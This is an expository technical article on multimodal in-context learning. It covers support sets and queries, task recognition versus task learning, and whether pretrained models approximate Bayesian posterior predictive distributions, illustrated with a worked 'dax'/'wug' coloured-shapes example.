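# In-context learning in multimodal models: predicting an answer from a query and a set of demonstrations

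## The prediction problem: a query, a support set and an answer

In-context learning means putting worked examples of a task in a pretrained model's prompt, along with a new case for the model to answer. The model's weights, which are the numbers learned during training, do not change. The practice developed with language models, which take only text, but a vision-language model (a pretrained model that takes images and text as input and produces text) can use examples that contain pictures in the same way. For example, a factory might give the model five photographs of machine parts, each followed by its part number, and then a sixth photograph with the number missing.

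Each worked example is a *demonstration*, and it has an image, a question or instruction, and the answer. The demonstrations in the prompt make up the *support set*, $S$. The new case is the *query*, $x$: an image with its own text, whose answer $y$ is missing. With $v$ for an image, $q$ for the text that goes with it and $a$ for an answer,

$$S = \{(v_1, q_1, a_1), \ldots, (v_K, q_K, a_K)\}, \qquad x = (v, q).$$

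A *shot* is one demonstration, so a K-shot prompt contains K of them and a zero-shot prompt contains none. The goal is to estimate

$$p(y \mid x, S),$$

the probability of each possible answer given the query and the support set. This is the *conditional predictive distribution*. The set-up is standard in current work: Allabadi, Sodano and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, for instance, condition a model on a set of image, question and answer triples and ask it to complete an image and question pair.

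Papers differ in how they use "support set" and "shot". *From Source Bias to Target Evidence* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) use "support set" for the larger collection from which a retrieval step picks the demonstrations. "Candidate pool" is a clearer name for that collection. Work on image classification often counts shots per class, as *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) does. A "5-way 1-shot" prompt then has one labelled image for each of five classes, which makes it a five-shot prompt when shots are counted as total demonstrations.

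### An example with coloured shapes

Suppose someone shows a model simple coloured shapes and names each one "dax" or "wug", two words with no established meaning. Two rules could lie behind the naming:

| Rule | "dax" | "wug" |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | red | blue |
| Shape rule | circle | square |

Suppose the support set holds only red circles named dax and blue squares named wug, and the query is a blue circle. The query is a wug if names follow colour and a dax if they follow shape. Both rules fit every demonstration, so the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Adding a named red square to the support set would show which rule applies, because it would be a dax under the colour rule and a wug under the shape rule.

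Made-up words of this kind come from developmental psychology. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) traces "dax" to a 1988 study by Landau and colleagues, which found that young children tend to take a new word as naming an object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same coloured-shapes task on three vision-language models. They presented, for example, a green cube as a "dax" and a yellow sphere as a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube and a green sphere. The models favoured shape overall, and in this task they favoured it more strongly when the examples were photographs than when they were written descriptions. The support set was consistent with either a shape rule or a colour rule, so none of these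 answers was a mistake, and the experiment measured the models' bias towards one rule or the other.

### The task, the distribution and the output

"The model's prediction" can mean several things, and they come apart.

The user has a task $\tau$ in mind, and that task has its own answer distribution, $p^*(y \mid x, \tau)$. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025), a theoretical treatment of classification, formalizes this by defining a task as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, which itself comes from a family of such distributions. If the user is following the colour rule, $p^*$ puts all its probability on "wug" for a blue circle. For a vaguer question, such as whether a room looks comfortable, the probability would be spread across several answers because people would disagree. The support set $S$ does not appear in $p^*$ because the demonstrations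 are evidence about which task the user means and do not affect the right answer.

The model computes something else, $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$, where $\theta$ stands for its fixed weights. It builds an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_L)$ is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, S) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\theta(y_\ell \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{\ell-1}, x, S).$$

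This gives every possible string some probability, including "a blue circle" and "I can't tell", not just the two words the user cares about.

Zhang and colleagues take the most probable answer, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the prediction as the highest-scoring answer in a fixed list of candidates. Software can also draw an answer at random according to the probabilities. Taking the maximum hides how confident the model is, since a model that barely prefers "wug" and a model that is nearly certain of it print the same word. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports accuracy and, separately, the probabilities of the visually correct label and of the answer the model would give by default, both normalised over a list of candidates.

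The separation matters most when the answer is wrong. If the model outputs "dax" and the user meant the label to depend on colour, the cause may be the weights, the way the software turned probabilities into a word, or neither. When the prompt contains only red circles and blue squares, the support set does not show whether the rule is colour or shape. No method could then recover $p^*$, so a gap between $p_\theta$ and $p^*$ is not always the model's error. It is sensible in this case to divide the probability between "dax" and "wug", as a Bayesian would by averaging over the two rules.

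### Conditioning and fine-tuning

The older way to use labelled examples is fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, draw the line there. Fine-tuning updates the weights on a labelled dataset for the task, typically thousands of examples or more. In what they call the few-shot setting the model gets a few demonstrations as conditioning, and they allow no weight updates. (Terms clash again at this point: Dong and colleagues reserve "few-shot learning" for methods that do adapt the parameters.)

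The difference is in where the examples go, and it does not depend on how many there are. Gupta, Storkey and Lapata (2025), in *Meta-Adaptive Prompt Distillation for Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, take a support set of the usual small size and compute the model's loss on it, $L_S$. They then take a few gradient steps on a small set of adjustable parameters, each of the form

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S,$$

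where $\alpha$ is the step size. The adapted model answers from $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$, with the examples now absorbed into $\theta'$, whereas in-context learning answers from $p_\theta(y \mid x, S)$. On VL-ICL Bench, a benchmark for learning from a few image examples, their method outperformed in-context learning by 21.2%. The comparison is not a pure one, since they had first trained the adjustable parameters to respond well to such steps. Still, it is a warning against assuming that conditioning extracts everything a handful of examples has to offer. The attraction of conditioning is mostly practical. One set of weights serves every task, and a user can switch from naming shapes to reading meters by editing the prompt. The price is that the demonstrations take up room in every prompt.

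### Where the formulation came from

The notation $P(y \mid x, S)$ goes back to Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They wanted an image classifier that could handle classes it had never met in training. Their network turns the query and each support image into a vector and measures the similarity between them. It converts the similarities into weights $a(x, x_i)$ that sum to one, and then adds up the support labels with those weights:

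$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} a(x, x_i)\, y_i.$$

If a query resembles the support image of a giraffe, the model assigns most of the probability to the label "giraffe". To make training resemble the test, the researchers repeatedly picked a few classes, took a small support set and a batch of test images from them, and adjusted the weights to raise $\log P(y \mid x, S)$. With five unfamiliar classes and one image of each, the best version without fine-tuning reached 44.2% accuracy on miniImageNet, a benchmark of small colour photographs, where guessing would give 20%. However, the model can only answer with one of the labels in $S$.

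GPT-3 used neither a special architecture nor special training. Brown and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then put the support set, usually 10 to 100 demonstrations, in the prompt and let the model continue the text. Answers could be any string. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, accuracy was 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more. They had not trained the model on support sets as such, so it is less obvious than with Matching Networks why its output should approximate $p(y \mid x, S)$.

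Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) extended in-context learning to images in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. For their system, *Frozen*, they kept a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained only an image encoder, whose outputs the language model could process alongside words. Its multimodal training used single images with captions, yet it could take several image-question-answer triples in a row, and its accuracy on the visual question-answering benchmark VQAv2 rose from 29.5% with no demonstrations to 38.2% with four. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, added training on web pages where pictures and text alternate. Their largest model improved from 56.3% with zero shots to 67.6% with 32 on the same benchmark, although its training sequences from those pages had at most five images each. Flamingo's "zero-shot" prompts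 did, however, contain two examples with the images removed.

These are old models and the scores are history, but the form of the problem has not changed since.

### The same-task assumption

A support set helps only if it bears on the query. The usual way to guarantee this is to assume that the demonstrations and the query, with its unseen answer, are independent draws from one distribution $D$:

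$$(v_i, q_i, a_i) \sim D \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad (v, q, y) \sim D.$$

Zhang and colleagues state this explicitly and then study what happens when it fails. Labelled examples from another domain have correct answers but the wrong sort of image or question. Unlabelled examples from the right domain have suitable images, but if the model has to fill in the answers itself, some will be wrong. Mismatched domains lowered accuracy in their baseline results on VQAv2 with four demonstrations, from 47.87% with demonstrations from VQAv2 itself to 35.79% with demonstrations from OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and 26.41% with demonstrations from PathVQA (pathology images).

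The assumption of independent random sampling is stronger than prediction needs, and researchers depart from it on purpose. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* balances the answer labels across demonstrations so that a model cannot gain just by copying the most common one. Choosing demonstrations for their similarity to the query also breaks independence. The coloured shapes example fits the assumption poorly too, since a support set of only red circles and blue squares is unlikely to be a random sample from a world that also contains blue circles. The same rule must link inputs to answers in both the demonstrations and the query.

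### Task recognition and task learning

A rise in accuracy from zero to 32 shots shows that the demonstrations improved the model's distribution over answers, but not what they contributed. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two possibilities in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

*Task recognition* means using the demonstrations to identify a task the model can already do, including the form the answer should take. Take photographs of cats and dogs with the answers "cat" and "dog". A vision-language model can name these animals without help. The demonstrations tell it that the user wants one word and not a caption. Formally, under pure task recognition the pairing carries no weight:

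$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Here $x_i$ is a demonstration's input and $y_i$ is its answer. Shuffling the answers among the demonstration photographs does not change the prediction for a new photograph.

*Task learning* means acquiring from the demonstrations a relation between inputs and answers that the model did not already have. For example, if the cats in the same photographs are labelled "dax" and the dogs "blicket", the correct answer depends on which label is paired with which animal, so swapping the labels should swap the prediction. The shapes example is also task learning.

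Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had already tested *Frozen* with both real and made-up names. With two classes and five different images of each, the model named the new image correctly about 66% of the time with real names and 58.9% with made-up ones, where chance was 50%. With five classes and made-up names, its accuracy was not significantly above chance.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities more systematically in text-only models, across 16 classification datasets. When the demonstrations had random labels, the models could use only task recognition, and accuracy stayed roughly flat with larger models and more demonstrations. Replacing the label words with arbitrary symbols required task learning, and accuracy then rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) later linked the two abilities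 in text models to different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the prompt.

High accuracy with real class names is weak evidence that a vision-language model has learned anything from its support set. Wang and colleagues report that most of the models they tested were near perfect on standard image benchmarks with no demonstrations, and often did worse with one per class. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2" lowered in-context accuracy. *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-aware Demonstrations* (2025) found that the short task text in each demonstration mattered more than the answer for both recognition and learning.

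The boundary is not sharp, however. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from tasks met in training, through familiar tasks in a new format, to skills learned from scratch, and they place the use of nonsense words near the from-scratch end. Yet a model that gets the blue circle right only had to attach "dax" and "wug" to features it could already tell apart before it saw the prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their own experiments may likewise be mapping the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning would be an advanced form of task recognition.

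## Why pretraining can yield this distribution, and how far it is Bayesian

Vision-language models are usually pretrained to predict each next token in a document, not to estimate $p(y \mid x, S)$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A little algebra shows that a conditional distribution minimizes the expected loss. It is harder to establish whether this is the distribution a user wants.

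### Log loss and the best possible predictor

Let $c$ be everything in the model's context, pictures included, and let $y$ be what follows. The training data come from some distribution with conditional probabilities $p(y \mid c)$, and the model predicts $q(y \mid c)$. For one fixed context, the expected log loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log q(y \mid c).$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log p(y \mid c)$ splits this into two parts:

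$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log p(y \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the continuation is. It does not depend on $q$, so training cannot reduce it. The other part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average extra log loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. It is never negative because the logarithm is concave, which makes $\sum_y p \log (q/p)$ at most $\log \sum_y q = 0$. The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every answer, so the best predictor is $q = p$.

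For example, suppose "wug" follows a certain context 80% of the time and "dax" follows it otherwise. The entropy is 0.722 bits, and a model that gives "wug" a probability of 0.8 has exactly that loss on average. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.340 bits, of which 0.618 is KL divergence. This overconfidence nearly doubles the log loss but doesn't change the accuracy, because both models rank "wug" first.

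Pretraining averages this quantity over all contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{entropy of } p(\cdot \mid c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid c))\big].$$

The $p$ in this formula is a probability under the training distribution, and the formula doesn't include the user's task. If photographs of a certain bolt usually appear on the web with one manufacturer's catalogue number, the best predictor of web pages will give that number, even to a factory that uses its own numbering system. If the factory puts its own labels in the prompt, they will shift the prediction as much as such labels would shift the best guess about how a training document continues.

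The average also weights each context by how often it occurs. A string of unrelated pictures labelled "dax" and "wug" is a very rare document, so a model could predict badly there with almost no increase in its training loss. Its predictions on such a prompt depend on how it generalises from more ordinary pages, which the derivation does not cover. The *connector*, the part of a vision-language model that turns image features into inputs for the language model, can also limit prediction. If it gives two colours the same representation, the best prediction the model can make is an average over both.

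### When the training data are a mixture of tasks

The optimum takes a more useful form if each training sequence arises in two steps. Nature first draws a task $\tau$ from a prior $p(\tau)$, and then draws labelled examples that all follow $\tau$. Provided the choice of inputs does not depend on the task, the conditional distribution of the next label is

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_\tau p(y \mid x, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid S), \qquad p(\tau \mid S) \propto p(\tau) \prod_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid x_i, \tau).$$

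Statisticians call this the *posterior predictive distribution*. It averages the answers that the tasks would give, weighting each task by its prior probability and by how well it fits the demonstrations.

The coloured shapes give a small case. Let the prior be 0.7 for the shape rule and 0.3 for the colour rule. These numbers are invented, though the lean towards shape matches what Allen and colleagues observed. Let each rule produce its own label with probability 0.9 and the other label with probability 0.1, to allow for slips. The query is the blue circle, which is a wug by colour and a dax by shape. With no demonstrations,

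$$p(\text{wug}) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34.$$

Now add a red square labelled dax. The colour rule gives that label with probability 0.9 and the shape rule with probability 0.1, so the colour rule's new weight is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.794,$$

and $p(\text{wug})$ becomes $0.794 \times 0.9 + 0.206 \times 0.1 \approx 0.735$.

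| Support set | Probability of the colour rule | $p(\text{wug})$ for the blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.300 | 0.340 |
| One red square labelled dax | 0.794 | 0.735 |
| Two red squares labelled dax | 0.972 | 0.878 |
| One red circle labelled dax | 0.300 | 0.340 |

The red circle doesn't change the odds between the rules, and a hundred red circles wouldn't either, because both rules predict their labels equally well. Each red square multiplies the odds in favour of colour by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7 to 243:7. A stronger prior for shape takes more red squares to overcome. If the prior for shape is 0.99, the colour rule is still slightly less probable than the shape rule after two red squares, and its probability reaches 0.88 after three. $p(\text{wug})$ never exceeds 0.9, however many squares the prompt contains, because even a user who certainly follows the colour rule makes a mistake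 one time in ten.

### Networks trained to make this prediction

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the log-loss argument into a training method. They choose a prior from which they can sample whole labelled datasets. At each step they sample a dataset, hide some of the labels, have a transformer predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset, and adjust the weights to lower the log loss. They never compute a posterior. By the derivation above, the loss equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to the network's output, plus a constant, so lowering the loss also lowers this divergence.

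They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth curves with an exact formula for the posterior predictive distribution. The network's means and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, even for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. For a harder prior with no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster. After training on simulated handwriting, a network could also classify characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, given a few labelled examples. These networks had no *positional encodings*, the signals that mark each item's position in a transformer's input, so the order of the examples could not affect their predictions. Pretrained vision-language models do have them, so their predictions can depend on the order.

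*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) provides a closer numerical check. In one of its tasks, each sequence follows a new random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the partner of a symbol it has not yet seen. The exact answer gives equal probability to every partner not yet taken. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings and the researchers trained on 100,000 sequences, so memorising them would not help. A small transformer came within about 0.001 bits of the exact distribution. The log-loss argument identifies the best prediction, but not every network can reach it. When the task was to recall one of 16 pairs from the context, a transformer was right every time, while an LSTM, an older design that compresses its input into a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance.

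"Bayesian" here describes only the function from a context to a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not mean the network keeps a probability distribution over its own weights or lists hypotheses internally.

In all of this work, the researchers chose the prior. Training fixes that prior in the weights, and Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) note in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that it is unclear how the network will behave under a different one. They address this by placing 20 datasets drawn from the new prior in the context, before the target dataset. Transformers they trained on inputs of this form closely matched a Bayesian calculation that also had to infer the prior from the extra datasets. Ordinary pretraining does not prepare a model for such inputs, so a user whose labels conflict with the training prior can do little except add demonstrations.

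### From ordinary documents to latent concepts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the coherence of long documents connects ordinary pretraining to the mixture of tasks, even though web pages are not labelled datasets drawn from a simple prior. A short biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict its later sentences well, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is reading. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" gives the same sort of clue, and the model can continue it by giving a nationality for Marie Curie.

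In their mathematical version, each document has a hidden *concept* $\tau$. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a generator that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step. The distribution of an answer after a prompt is then an average over concepts:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, S, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid x, S)\, d\tau.$$

Let $\tau^*$ be the concept behind the prompt and $n$ the number of demonstrations. Applying Bayes' rule, and dividing by the probability of the prompt under $\tau^*$, gives every concept the weight

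$$p(\tau)\, \exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\tau)\big), \qquad r_n(\tau) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S, x \mid \tau)}{p(S, x \mid \tau^*)}.$$

If $r_n(\tau)$ converges to a negative number for each wrong concept, the weights of those concepts shrink exponentially, leaving all the weight on $\tau^*$ in the limit. For example, each red square multiplies the shape rule's relative weight by one ninth, so $r_n = \log(1/9)$. For red circles, $r_n$ is zero, so the relative weight of the two rules never changes.

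The difficulty is that prompts do not look like pretraining documents. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". A prompt made of independent examples is full of such jumps, and under the pretraining distribution they are improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Xie and colleagues handle this with a set of assumptions. The model has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly. A delimiter such as a line break separates the examples and does not strongly favour a wrong concept. Each example begins in roughly the way that text after a delimiter begins in pretraining. The prompt's concept is one of those found in pretraining, and the prompt is not strictly impossible under it. With examples of $k$ tokens, they then require, for every wrong concept $\tau$,

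$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side is the evidence that one example provides against $\tau$, summed over its tokens. The right side bounds the distortion from the unnatural jumps. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges, as $n$ grows, to the most probable answer under the prompt's own distribution, which gives the lowest possible error rate. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, and every token of the input counts as evidence, as does the answer. If some wrong concepts are too similar to rule out, the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ under further conditions.

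This result concerns the top answer in the limit of many demonstrations. It does not guarantee that the probabilities that make up $p(y \mid x, S)$ are right after four demonstrations.

To test the theory, the researchers built GINC, a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on it and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, accuracy was 60.2% for a 4-layer transformer, 81.2% for a 12-layer one and 84.7% for a 16-layer one. The two larger models had the same loss on held-out pretraining text, so pretraining loss alone does not determine how well a model uses examples. The LSTM beat all three at 95.8%, possibly because it resembles a hidden Markov model. In-context learning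 disappeared when the corpus had only one concept, and also when its token transitions were random.

It also failed when the prompts came from concepts missing from the corpus. An exact Bayesian average has to fail on such prompts, because a task with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the demonstrations show. On this account, a model can learn the dax and wug rule from a prompt only if pretraining already covered something like "made-up names attached to colours", even if only as a combination of familiar pieces. This is consistent with task learning being an advanced form of task recognition, as Pan and colleagues suspect it may be.

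The argument extends to vision-language models only by analogy so far, because the proof covers tokens from a finite vocabulary and answers one token long. The pictures and text on a web page, like those used to train Flamingo, plausibly share a hidden concept. *Frozen* was trained on single captioned images, which don't have a concept shared across several examples, so its ability to use several examples presumably came from the language model's earlier training on text.

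### Exchangeability and the martingale test

One result on GINC fits poorly with the Bayesian reading. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each set of four examples and found that accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In the coloured shapes calculation, order cannot matter. A red square labelled dax multiplies the odds for colour by nine and one labelled wug divides them by nine, so together they return the odds to 3:7 in either order.

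The general property is *exchangeability*. A sequence of observations $Z_1, \ldots, Z_\ell$ is exchangeable if every reordering $\sigma$ has the same probability:

$$p(Z_1, \ldots, Z_\ell) = p(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(\ell)}).$$

Any Bayesian average over tasks with independent examples assigns a sequence of examples the same probability in any order, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. Under mild conditions, a predictor that does this for sequences of every length is equivalent to such an average. Order sensitivity therefore looks like direct evidence against the Bayesian theory.

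Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built their tests on a consequence of exchangeability, the *martingale property*:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \ldots, z_n) \quad \text{for all } k > 0.$$

Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. Equivalently, if a model fills in some missing observations from its own predictions and then forecasts again, its new forecast should on average equal the original. For example, when the prompt contains one red square labelled dax, $p(\text{wug})$ for the blue circle is 0.735. If the model then labels another red square itself, it answers dax with probability 0.735, which would raise $p(\text{wug})$ for the blue circle to 0.878, and wug with probability 0.265, which would lower it to 0.34. The average is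 $0.735 \times 0.878 + 0.265 \times 0.34 \approx 0.735$, which matches the original forecast. A higher average would mean that the model had become more confident by conditioning on its own guesses.

The researchers ran three synthetic experiments on text. In each, they gave language models a dataset, had them continue it many times, and compared statistics of the continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian reference model.

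- The coin experiment used 50 flips with a true bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Over continuations of 25 flips most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, violations became more frequent.
- In the Gaussian experiment the models saw 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the main comparison, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the expected range.
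- The clinical experiment listed 80 imaginary patients in words, each with or without a symptom and a disease. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated the property.

As observations accumulated in the coin data, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than that of the Bayesian reference. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This is hard to dispute as a claim about exact equivalence, but it does not show that pretraining failed to produce a good predictor of documents. Real documents are not exchangeable. The third sentence of a biography depends on the second, and Xie and colleagues' own model of pretraining documents includes this kind of dependence. Even a perfect predictor of web text might therefore treat the fifth item in a list differently from the first. To pass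 the test, it would have to infer from the prompt that order carries no information, and then ignore the order. The models in the study are also old now, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been through instruction tuning, a later stage of training whose objective is no longer simply to predict documents. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may be why those two did worse than GPT-3 on the coins.

### What order sensitivity costs

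Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that exact equivalence fails and ask how much log loss this adds. Let $b$ be the Bayesian prediction. If the data follow the Bayesian model, the extra log loss a language model accumulates over a sequence equals the sum of the KL divergences from $b$ to the model's predictions at each step. The derivation is the opening one with $b$ in place of the truth. If these divergences are small, a model could fail every test of exchangeability and still predict nearly as well as $b$.

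Their order-averaging theorem isolates the part of the cost that comes from order. Write $q^g$ for the model's prediction when the support set appears in order $g$, and $\bar q$ for the average of those predictions over orders. If $b$ depends only on the contents of the set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim b}\big[\log \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log q^g(y)\big] \ge 0.$$

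The proof takes two lines: add and subtract $\log \bar q$ inside the KL divergence, then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. $J$ is the price of committing to one arbitrary order, and it is zero when order has no effect. Suppose the right probability for "wug" is 0.735 and the model gives 0.635 with the demonstrations in one order and 0.835 in the other. The average is exactly right, so the whole cost is $J$, and it comes to about 0.04 bits per prediction. (Averaging over orders as a practical technique belongs with the other ways of reading out an answer.)

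For their main measurements, Chlon and colleagues gave random sequences of symbols to two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. After $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $m$, the Bayesian reference gives a symbol that has appeared $n_a$ times probability $(n_a + \tfrac12)/(n + \tfrac m2)$. With 256 symbols in the support set, the excess code length per prediction (the extra log loss relative to the reference) was as follows:

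| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols (Bernoulli) | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| Four symbols (categorical) | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These small KL divergences are for a floored predictor, not the models' raw output. The researchers rescaled the probabilities over the allowed symbols, then mixed 99% of the result with 1% of a uniform distribution so that no symbol could have a probability near zero and cause an enormous loss. This mixing can add at most 0.0145 bits to the KL divergence, but it can remove much more if a model was ever badly overconfident, so the raw figures may be higher. The rescaling had little effect because the models had already put more than 99.9% of their probability on the allowed symbols.

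A more serious reservation is that the task differs from most multimodal prompts in size and kind. Few prompts contain 256 image demonstrations. With only four symbols of support on the four-way task, the order-averaged predictions of the two models differed from the reference by 0.116 and 0.132 bits. (These figures use the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the table, so they are not exactly comparable with it.) The models also put about 15% of their probability on something other than the four symbols. Symbol sequences also lack the inputs that demonstrations have. The nearest equivalent in the paper is a set of linear regression tasks, where the model is given pairs of digits and predicts the second digit of a new pair. The gap was larger there, at 0.131 bits for the 7B model and 0.160 for the 14B model with 100 pairs, and more than 0.3 bits for both when each answer depended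 on two inputs.

Results with small support sets do at least show that the models' resemblance to Bayesian prediction goes beyond matching observed frequencies. A predictor that repeats the observed frequencies gives zero probability to any symbol it has not seen. With four symbols of support, the models were much closer to the Bayesian formula than to that predictor, by about 0.8 bits on the four-way task. By 256 symbols, the formula and the frequency predictor give nearly the same predictions, so the comparison cannot distinguish them.

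The effect of input order varied a good deal between applications. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, using one order instead of averaging over 16 raised Qwen2.5-7B's loss by about 0.003 bits per question. When the model answered factual questions from a set of retrieved passages, the increase was about 0.15 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for Llama 3.1. Under a bound that Chlon and colleagues prove, even an average increase of 0.02 bits allows two random orders to give probabilities that typically differ by up to 17 percentage points. Such differences matter more for a single borderline case than for a long-run score.

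Positional encodings appear to cause this sensitivity to order. Small transformers trained from scratch without them had no order sensitivity beyond rounding error. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each demonstration cut the variance between orders about 21-fold but slightly raised the log loss. On a task that gave the first demonstration a special role, the same change raised the loss more than fivefold. The theorem applies only where order carries no information about the task, and the order of worked solutions may carry some. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that language models' accuracy varied little between orders when they had many classification examples, but on reasoning tasks with written-out steps the variation grew as examples were added.

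In other tests on text, evidence moved models in the right direction, but findings differ on how accurate the updates were. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) traced most of the error to poor starting assumptions about coins and found the updates themselves consistent with Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed the rule more consistently. In *BayesBench* (2026), however, updates on a similar coin task were often the wrong size. Smaller models stayed too close to even odds. Larger models updated more clearly in the right direction, but they frequently became nearly certain when the flips did not justify it. Such overconfidence would greatly increase log loss but might not change accuracy.

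### Evidence with images

All of these tests on pretrained models used text or symbols. No published study appears to have run the martingale test with image demonstrations, or compared a pretrained vision-language model's answers after such demonstrations with a known posterior predictive distribution. The claim that pretrained vision-language models approximate a posterior predictive distribution is therefore an extrapolation.

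The nearest work is by Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, who borrowed their method from the study of human perception. They asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line or the ratio of two lengths, from a picture, from text or from both. A Bayesian observer who sees imperfectly will pull each estimate towards the average of what it has seen before:

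$$\text{estimate} = (1 - w) \times \text{measurement} + w \times \text{prior mean},$$

and $w$ should rise when the picture is blurred. More accurate models tended to shift $w$ in the right direction, but accuracy was no guarantee. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect at judging distances in a maze from a written description, yet when it also had the picture it gave the picture too much weight. The context in these experiments held earlier trials with the model's own answers. There were no labelled demonstrations, so the study tests how models combine noisy evidence and does not show whether they infer a labelling rule from pictures.

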